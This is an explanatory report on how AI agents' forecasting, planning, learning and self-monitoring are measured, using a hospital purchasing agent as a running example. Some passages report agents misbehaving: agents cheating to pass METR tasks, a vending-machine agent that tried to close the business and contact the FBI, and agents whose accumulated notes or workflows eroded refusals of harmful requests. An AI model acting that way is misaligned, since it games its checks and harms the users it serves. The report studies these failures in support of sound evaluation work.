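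In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters it for relevance and combines forecasts from several models. Its score therefore reflects how well the system finds and weighs information as well as its final judgement, but does not measure how much each contributed.

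Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the superforecasters made them largely alone, although research has found that teams do better. Forecasters also see a recent market price for each market question, and forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated almost perfectly with those prices.

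Dominus measured how much the displayed market price affects scores. An entrant that submitted this price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. The benchmark's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, so they would have scored higher by copying it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. An agent may therefore earn a respectable score on market questions with little independent analysis. However, the superforecasters also had the prices, so access to them does not by itself favour the AI systems.

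Newer contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the forecasting platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20.03. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer contest. But in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The best AI systems are now roughly level with the best people on ordinary questions.

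A hospital would often need a conditional forecast, such as how likely a shortage would be if it changed suppliers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute think AI systems are still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts. The institute is preparing a benchmark to measure the difference.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

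A task is verifiable if a program or an answer key can check the result, as with the physics problems. In an open-ended task, the agent must also decide what would count as a good answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. If they are right, scores on verifiable tasks increasingly overstate how well agents analyse information in open-ended ones.

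*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. They gave one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other's 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

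The agents had managed all the engineering, but their analysis was poor. They rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets, then presented these weak negative results as real findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared. Chandra and colleagues have a similar impression from physics. They find agents poor at replacing an intractable problem with a simpler, equally interesting one, though they have no figures for this.

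This is good evidence of a gap, but it doesn't show that the gap is growing. That would require measuring performance on both kinds of task at several dates, and Kirgis and colleagues studied two papers in a single period. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which did best on the physics problems, so comparing the two sets of results would exaggerate the gap. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach.

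Blind reviewers have judged AI-written research more favorably. In 2025, a paper by the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop, and a main conference accepted a paper that another system, Zochi, produced with some human help. Kirgis and colleagues give good reasons to discount such successes. Developers can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances, and chance plays a large part in reviewing. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

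The forecasting results fit a simple divide less well. Deciding which evidence matters to a one-off political event takes judgement, yet bots nearly closed a large gap with professionals in about a year. But every forecast can eventually be checked against what happened, and developers can rerun their systems on past questions to see which changes help. Agents may improve fastest wherever developers can get frequent, reliable scores, even on tasks that require judgement. That would explain why research papers lag, since grading each one takes an expert days. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, which would begin to show whether the gap is widening.

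## How is an agent's planning measured?

Planning is easier to test than open-ended analysis when the rules are explicit, because a program can check whether a plan would work. But a plan can fail in several ways. The hospital's purchasing agent might draw up a schedule that exceeds the budget, get an order wrong while carrying out a sound schedule, or keep to the schedule after a supplier has gone out of business. Formal planning problems test the plan itself. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, reflects whether an agent can complete a long task. Simulated businesses run for months of simulated time, so they can also show what an agent does when its plan stops working.

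### Plans that a program can check

Blocksworld is a classic formal planning problem. The task is to rearrange blocks on a table, holding one block at a time and moving a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan works:

1. Lift C off A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Put B on C.
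5. Pick up A.
6. Put A on B.

The problem is hard because the order of the moves matters. An agent that starts by putting B on C buries A under both. If it instead clears A and puts it on B, it has achieved half the goal but must take A off again before it can move B.

Researchers write such problems in a formal language that defines what each action requires and what it changes. A checking program then follows the plan one action at a time. It rejects the plan if any action breaks a rule or the final arrangement is wrong, so a single illegal move invalidates a 500-step plan.

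Early language models could not reliably solve even simple problems in PlanBench, a 2023 planning dataset whose Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need no more than 16 steps. Several researchers concluded that language models match patterns in text and cannot plan.

That conclusion no longer holds. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested newer models on much harder problems, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They generated 45 new examples of each of eight problem types from an international planning competition, so that models could not have memorised the answers. One type involves a lift carrying passengers to their floors, and another involves a kitchen making sandwiches for children with allergies. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and any valid plan counted, however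 long. For comparison, classical planners, which are specialised search programs, had up to 30 minutes per problem.

They also ran a version of every problem with the meaningful names replaced by random strings. An action called "drive" might become "xqzt", while its rules stayed the same. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but a model that relies on knowing what trucks and cities are can no longer use that knowledge.

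| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its successes when the names changed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6%. The stronger models therefore depend much less on familiar words. However, Gemini wrote far more reasoning on the renamed problems and sometimes reached its length limit, so a few of its failures may be due to that limit rather than a lack of skill.

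Memory of similar problems could still have helped Gemini. Its reasoning traces, the text it wrote while working, show that it often recognised four of the eight problem types despite the random names, but never the other four. However, the number of problems it solved fell by seven in each group, so recognition does not seem to explain why its score fell so little.

The evidence for Gemini's narrow win over the best planner is weaker than the evidence for its resistance to renaming. The win comes from two types of problem in which the same few actions repeat, the sandwich problems and one about collecting spanners. On the other six types together, Gemini solved 156 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 181. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from scratch. This method always works, so a long Blocksworld plan can show accurate tracking of the blocks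 more than foresight. Asking for the shortest plan would rule the method out, and classical planners keep a decisive advantage on problems that ask for one. They also typically solve a problem in seconds on a single processor, while the models need large clusters of chips. A practical agent might work best by calling a planner as a tool, but its score would then not measure the model's own planning.

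Formal problems isolate planning well because they supply every relevant fact and every action has a predictable result, so an agent cannot fail by missing a document or mishandling a website. Because the results are predictable, these problems also cannot test how an agent copes when a step goes wrong.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR measures agents on whole tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon metric. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human.

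To find out how long each task takes, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt it as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals generally get the same instructions and resources as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If one person finishes in 30 minutes and another in two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human times and relies on experts' estimates.

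An agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it got a passing score by cheating, and METR fits a curve to the corrected results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls each time the task doubles in length. This is the same curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues took from educational testing, with human time in place of difficulty.

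Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and b is 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter, so the chance is about 77%. The chance reaches 80% when the task is about 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, or about 12 minutes long, so the agent is fairly dependable only on tasks much shorter than its horizon.

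A horizon measures how long tasks take people rather than how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks near its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length evidently makes many of these tasks easy or hard for it.

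Kwa and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes and that the best models' horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

METR therefore added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts the longest horizon of a public model at 27 hours on those with checkable answers. It estimates that horizons are now doubling every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

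Some of the new tasks call for judgement, and models did worse on these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How exact are the horizons?

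The trend in time horizons is more robust than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62. METR (2026) examined its own modelling choices and found that capping task length at eight hours lowers the 50% horizon by only 10–15%.

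The shape of the curve is another assumption. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler rule, in which an agent has the same chance of going fatally wrong in each minute of a task's human length. Success would then halve with every additional horizon's length:

P = 2^(−t/h)

Under this rule, the agent with a 60-minute horizon would complete 6% of four-hour tasks instead of 23%, and its 80% horizon would be 19 minutes instead of 12. The two curves agree at 60 minutes, where P is one half by definition, and differ most on the long tasks that matter for judging how much an agent could do unsupervised.

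The same proportional increase in task time can also add different amounts of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. They found that it hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means that ability is not necessarily growing steadily when the horizon doubles at a steady rate.

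### What a horizon measures besides planning

A job can take a person a long time for reasons unrelated to planning. Someone new to a program may spend an hour reading its manual, while a model that learned the manual in training starts at once. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and skill with tools. They do not list planning, though it probably contributes to several of these.

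METR excludes some tasks that are long only because there is a lot to do. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a team could divide them up. In the remaining tasks, later steps depend on earlier ones. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault. The agent must keep track of what it has tried and recover from dead ends, but it has little opportunity to plan far ahead, because nobody knows the next fault until it appears.

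An agent's horizon could therefore double because its model knows more or makes fewer mistakes with its tools, while its planning stays the same. Evaluators could separate these causes by giving the agent a sound plan at the start of each task. A sharp rise in its success rate would mean that poor planning had been limiting it, while little change would mean that the agent had trouble carrying out the plan.

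METR's tasks also leave out conditions that make planning difficult in ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points to several that METR itself had listed. Few of the original tasks required careful use of a limited resource, very few punished mistakes, and none involved other agents. The purchasing agent has a fixed budget, cannot always cancel an order and must deal with suppliers who have their own interests. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at different absolute levels. But the objection is a good reason not to apply a time horizon measured on software tasks to a purchasing job.

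Companies' records of their own work suggest how large the difference can be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on internal research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours for October, far short of 27 hours. Success also depended on the kind of work, with agents managing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

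In a similar comparison at 80% success, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds task lengths of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam takes this as proof that the well-known charts badly mislead about real work. However, part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might finish up to ten times faster. A task that takes METR's contractors a day could therefore count as a one-hour task inside a company. The companies' tasks are also messier, and some may have been ambiguous or impossible. Naam adjusts the OpenAI figure for this, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain.

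### Running a simulated business

In most of METR's tasks, difficulty rises with length. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, tried to separate the two with a test made up of a long series of simple steps. An agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The test is meant to isolate long-term coherence, the ability to keep pursuing a goal sensibly over a long period.

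Performance often deteriorated as the runs went on. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong after the agent misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or started working on an irrelevant problem. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that its stock had arrived on the expected date and tried to fill the machine too early. When that failed, it decided that the business had collapsed, tried to close it and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. It would have been better to check the delivery again later.

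Agents rarely recovered from episodes like this. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and the point at which the run's history outgrew the model's context window, so limited memory does not adequately explain them. The models they tested date from early 2025, and agents have since become far better at long tasks. The failures are still a useful guide to what a tester should look for, but not to how often a current agent would fail.

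Newer simulations are longer or more complicated. *AutoVend* (2026), which has agents operate vending machines at multiple sites, describes several of them. Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year, and in a companion version several agents each run one machine and compete with one another. RetailBench simulates a supermarket, and E-Commerce Bench simulates up to four online shops that share a warehouse. In all of these, a decision about stock affects the agent's cash long afterwards, so a poor plan leaves the agent with less money even if each order looked reasonable at the time.

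Most business simulations score an agent mainly by how much money it ends up with, which reveals little about its planning. Suppose two purchasing agents each finish a simulated year £20,000 under budget and so get the same score. One chose its suppliers well throughout. The other kept buying from a supplier that had doubled its prices in March, didn't notice until June, and made up the loss only because the price of gloves happened to fall. Some newer benchmarks address this by measuring progress along the way or by tracing gains and losses to particular actions.

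An evaluator can test whether an agent revises a failing plan by deliberately making the plan fail. In a simulated business, for example, the evaluator might close a supplier on a date the agent cannot predict, then record how many days the agent takes to change its orders and how much money the delay costs. This measures the agent's response more directly than its final balance does, because the balance also depends on everything else that happened during the year.

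There is little direct evidence on how well current agents revise long plans. Kwa and colleagues describe agents adapting better to mistakes, but on software tasks, where an error message or a failed test often shows immediately that something is wrong. Kirgis and colleagues studied research agents, which mostly failed to change course even when AI reviewers pointed out their mistakes. A failing business plan is more like the research case because sales may decline slowly and for many possible reasons, so the agent has to decide for itself that the plan is at fault.

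### Testing the purchasing agent

The hospital could write this month's orders as a formal problem, with the budget, the manager's signature and the filters' nine-day deadline as rules. Since delivery takes seven days, a program would reject any plan that orders the filters after the second day. Replacing the item names with random ones would show whether the agent puts the filters first because it compared the stock figures with the delivery times or because it associates dialysis with urgency. An agent that relies on the association will put the wrong item first in a month when the hospital has plenty of filters and is almost out of gloves.

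The excellent results on formal problems do not show how well a model would do on the hospital's problem. Corrêa and colleagues left out problems with quantities and durations, and this problem has both a budget and deadlines. Even a perfect score would not show whether the agent can get the figures right itself, because the formal version supplies them.

To measure a time horizon, the hospital would have to time experienced purchasing officers on several dozen jobs, from checking an invoice to renegotiating a year's contracts. Using METR's figure instead would be misleading. With a horizon of 27 hours and b at 0.6, the formula predicts 96% success on a 40-minute task, but that prediction applies only to tasks that resemble METR's software work. A horizon based on the hospital's own jobs would help managers decide how large a job they could give the agent without checking the result. If the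 agent failed at a contract renegotiation, they would still have to read the record of the run to find out whether it had planned badly or misread a price.

A simulated year could include late deliveries, price rises and a supplier that closes without warning, to test whether the agent detects a missing order and finds another source before the wards run out. The hospital would need to repeat the simulation, because the same agent can do well in one run and badly in the next. It would also need to count shortages, not just spending, because an agent that fails to order filters will spend less.

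## How is an agent's learning from experience measured?

The hospital's purchasing agent has many chances to learn during a simulated year, but its final balance does not show whether it handled the tenth late delivery better than the first. To measure learning, an evaluator has to give the agent a series of related tasks, let it keep information from each one, and compare its later results with its earlier ones. Few such tests exist, and Burnell and colleagues list learning among the abilities that existing benchmarks cover poorly.

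### Where an agent keeps what it learns

The simplest place for an agent to keep what it learns is its current context, the text that the model reads at each step. If a supplier rejects an order because it lacks a department code, the agent can add the code to its next order because the rejection is still in its context. The model can read only a limited amount of text, so during a long job the harness has to cut the oldest part or replace it with a summary, which developers call compaction. When the job ends, the agent loses what it learned this way unless the harness saves it.

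Stored notes, such as the purchasing agent's note to allow a supplier five extra days, last from one job to the next. An agent can also save full records of past jobs, or programs it has written, such as one that converts every quote to a price per glove.

An agent can also learn through changes to its model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. These changes can affect everything the model does. Nobody can find and remove a bad habit in the weights the way a manager can read and delete a bad note.

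Agents in use in 2026 all learn within their context, and many also keep notes from one job to the next. Agents that retrain their own models as they work remain mostly a research topic. Developers more often train a new version of the model and release it to everyone.

### Separating learning from easier tasks

Suppose ten copies of the purchasing agent each work through the same 100 jobs, keeping notes as they go. They complete 40% of the first ten jobs and 70% of the last ten. The last ten jobs may have been easier, which could explain the 30-point gain, so the evaluator runs ten more copies through the same jobs in the same order and erases their notes after each job.

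| | First ten jobs | Last ten jobs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| Memory off | 40% | 45% | +5 points |

The copies without memory carried nothing over, so their five-point rise must come from easier jobs. Memory accounts for the remaining 25 points.

The evaluator needs to run more than one copy of each kind, because a note from the third job can influence the next 97. A copy that happens to write a bad note early may do badly throughout, and the evaluator could mistake this bad luck for an inability to learn. A learning curve, which plots success over all 100 jobs, also shows whether the agents were still improving at the end or had stopped after the first 20.

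The 25 points describe the whole system, because they depend on how well the model writes notes, how well the harness later finds the right one, and how well the model uses it. An evaluator can partly separate these factors by giving one model the notes that another wrote.

Transfer is improvement on new kinds of jobs, which improvement on familiar ones does not guarantee. Suppose the agent starts buying for the hospital's pharmacy, which has different suppliers. If it completes 55% of the pharmacy's jobs with its old notes and 45% without them, the notes add ten percentage points. Retention is how much of a gain lasts over time. To measure it, the evaluator could give the agent 200 unrelated jobs and then return to the original kind. If the agent now completes 60% with memory and still 45% without, it has kept 15 of its 25 points. The agent may have overwritten some useful notes, or the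 harness may no longer find them among the new ones.

Two benchmarks apply this approach to sequences of tasks. StreamBench, from 2024, gives an agent a stream of problems such as database queries and medical diagnoses, with feedback after each on whether its answer was right. LifelongAgentBench, from 2025, uses tasks that share skills, so that earlier tasks can help with later ones. LifelongAgentBench found that showing agents records of their past work had limited benefit, because many records were irrelevant and they used up the model's context. More memory is therefore not always better, and testing the same agent without memory can show when memory does harm.

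### Games without instructions

The best-known test of learning within a context is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games that the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that a model cannot rely on what it read in training.

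According to *VISTA* (2026), each game has several levels that share mechanics but add new objects or rules, so an agent has to use what it learned on earlier levels. In an invented example, a player might discover on level 1 that pressing a key slides a blue square until it hits a wall, and on level 2 that yellow tiles reverse the controls. The player might then need both facts on level 3.

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people playing for the first time:

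level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

Here a is the agent's number of actions and h is roughly the median for the people who completed the level. A level that the agent doesn't finish scores zero. Later levels count more, and in a five-level game the last has five times the weight of the first.

Suppose people need ten actions for each of five levels. An agent finishes level 1 in ten actions and levels 2 and 3 in 20 each, then gets stuck. Its first three level scores are 100%, 25% and 25%, and its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 15%. An agent can therefore finish most of the levels and still get a low score. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the score measures how much experience the agent needed, and the time and money spent on reasoning between moves don't affect it.

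The foundation reports that humans can solve every game, but a typical person may not be able to. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation accepted a game if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for each level also excludes everyone who failed to complete it, so the agent is compared with the more successful players.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% by September. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

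### How much the harness remembers

These near-perfect scores depend on how much information the harness keeps between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. Astra wrote dense notes, with its own shorthand for object positions and remaining moves. Its best score with this harness was 62.7%. It reached 99.9% with a second harness that also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises older material. The gap was wider at the "low" reasoning setting, where the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

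Earlier models showed the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the tripled scores to the same two features, retained reasoning and compaction. They raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. In ARC Prize's November results, GPT-6.2 Astra ranks above Claude Fable 5.2.

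If a capability is what a system can do when properly equipped, the harness with the higher score measures it better. The lower score shows how well a model selects the information it will need later, which matters for an agent whose only long-term memory is a file of notes. Neither harness is a true no-memory control, because both let the model keep some information.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts memory settings that any customer can use, but not a harness built for the benchmark. Results from one specially built harness support this distinction. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. Most of the gain on the first game probably came from the harness designers' knowledge of similar games.

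### Learning the rules or already knowing them

Developers may also have trained newer models on similar games, since the format has been public since March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Claude Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it cannot have learned them from that game. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. This is a single benchmark, and it cannot show what Anthropic trained the model on, but it shows why solving a game quickly does not prove that a model learned its rules quickly.

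A better control is to have the agent play the same game both with and without being told the rules. If it does equally well both ways, having to discover the rules was no obstacle. If it does badly even when told the rules, the problem is in planning or in reading the game, not in learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) makes this comparison using text games with hidden rules.

*DiG-bench* also describes text games that imitate five public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 29 steps per level and people needed 47, although the same model had scored only 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. Its low score there may therefore have come more from the visual format than from difficulty learning rules. The comparison is approximate, because text cannot reproduce some of the spatial puzzles and the public games are easier than the private ones used for the official score.

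ARC-AGI-3 is now of little use for comparing the best models when they have full use of their memory. It also never tested whether agents carry what they learn from one job to the next, since learning one game helps little with another. For example, a purchasing agent that learns the ordering system quickly on Monday may still know nothing about it on Tuesday.

### When experience makes an agent less safe

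A learning curve shows whether an agent completes more tasks with experience, but that experience can also change how safely the agent behaves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested this by letting agents build up notes, write tools, revise their own workflows or retrain their models.

In one experiment, Shao and colleagues had a coding agent spend three rounds fixing real software bugs and summarising the strategies that had worked. They then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without those strategies in its context. In a second experiment, a search program rearranged an agent's workflow to make it better at ordinary coding. The final workflow wrote three answers and combined them. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer even when it was the most dangerous, although the workflow looked harmless. Shao and colleagues then tried to repair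 both agents by instructing the first to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, and the second to pay attention to safety when combining answers.

| | Before | After | After, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Notes: harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
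| Workflow: harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The instructions helped, but neither agent became as safe as it had been at the start. The fall in refusals is striking because the notes contained coding strategies and the model's weights had not changed. However, the lessons in the notes may not have caused it, since any long text about programming might make a model treat the next request as routine coding. An evaluator could check this by adding a third condition with equally long notes that contain no lessons from experience.

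Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 short histories in which an action had earned good ratings, and followed each with a request for which that action was wrong. In one, a medical agent that had done well by reassuring people advised deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the misleading pattern in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, they never acted unsafely. Telling the models to treat memories as references reduced the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. These results show that the problem can occur, but because the histories were designed to mislead, they don't measure how often it would occur in ordinary use. A purchasing agent could still make the same mistake if ward staff praised it for fast orders and it learned that waiting for the manager's signature lowers its ratings.

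The change can be sudden. Shao and colleagues ran a customer service agent through 100 simulated conversations and tested it on ten requests after every ten conversations. Its safety was stable until the test after the 60th conversation, when its safety collapsed. In the preceding ten conversations, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds please customers. The size of the collapse is uncertain because each test had only ten requests, but the agent's records support the explanation that this lesson caused it.

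Safety declined more slowly with retraining. One family of models set its own coding problems and trained on the solutions, and its safety fell gradually over 200 training steps, even though the training material contained nothing openly harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. Another agent that retrained itself to operate a computer stopped avoiding fake websites that steal passwords.

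The results on tools are weaker evidence that experience reduces safety. Shao and colleagues inserted malicious code into popular programs and tested whether six models would reject them. The best model did so only 7% of the time, or 69% when instructed to check for danger. This shows that the agents were careless about new tools from the outset, not that experience made them careless.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may do better or worse. The experiments still show that ordinary, useful experience can make an agent less safe and that a simple instruction may not restore its safety.

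### Testing an agent that keeps changing

A test before release measures an agent as it is when first deployed. By June, the hospital's agent may have hundreds of notes that no tester has seen, and another hospital's copy will have different ones. The EU's code lists learning new tasks among its possible sources of risk, but a pre-release score cannot show what a particular copy will learn.

One response is to repeat the tests. The tester should use a copy of the agent with its current notes, then discard the copy so that the test doesn't become part of the agent's experience. The notes may contain confidential information, so the hospital might have to run the tests itself instead of sending the agent back to its developer.

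Thorough tests are expensive. Each of Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,000 and $50,000. Short tests are cheap but miss occasional failures. An agent that acts unsafely on 5% of requests has about a 60% chance of passing a ten-request test. If the agent handles 30 requests a day and the hospital tests it monthly, a sudden change in its behavior just after a test could affect about 900 requests before anyone notices. Extra tests after unusual events, such as a complaint or a large batch of new notes, would shorten the gap between tests.

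The other response is to limit what the agent can remember. Erasing its notes after every job keeps it close to the version the developer tested, but would lose the whole 25-point gain in the earlier example. The hospital could instead let the agent record facts, such as delivery dates, but not general advice to itself. That would block a note like "managers prefer orders without delays", along with some useful lessons. A manager could also approve each note, but this takes time, and the manager may not recognise a dangerous one. For example, a note that refunds lead to high ratings is true and looks like good customer service.

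The hospital can combine the two by letting the agent collect notes for a month, testing it with them, and then keeping those notes fixed until the next test. The agent would always work from tested notes, but it would learn nothing new between tests. If a reliable supplier began delivering late, the agent could keep ordering dialysis filters on the old schedule for weeks.

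## How is an agent's monitoring of itself measured?

An agent working from outdated notes does less damage if it notices that a delivery is late and asks a manager what to do. Researchers often call this metacognition or self-awareness, but those words cover at least five abilities:

- Predicting success means estimating, for example, a 60% chance of completing a contract renewal before starting it.
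- Noticing errors means seeing that an order lists 600 boxes of gloves when the hospital needs 300.
- Stopping or asking for help means holding back an order when the agent cannot tell which filter fits.
- Reporting on internal states means giving answers about its own processing, such as how sure it is, that depend on what is happening inside the model.
- Knowing its situation means working out facts such as what it may spend, who checks its orders and which file sets its limits.

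An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. It might predict its success rate accurately and still overlook the errors in its orders.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how well an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, used earlier for forecasts, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose the purchasing agent completes six of ten jobs. If it states 90% confidence every time, each success adds 0.01 and each failure adds 0.81, for an average of 0.33. If it states 60% every time, each success adds 0.16 and each failure adds 0.36, for an average of 0.24.

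The 60% agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a manager choose which jobs to check. For that, the agent needs discrimination, the ability to give its successes higher confidence than its failures. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

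| Confidence stated on the ten jobs | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every job | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on every job | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 95% on the six successes, 90% on the four failures | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 80% on five successes and one failure, 30% on the rest | 0.16 | 0.79 |

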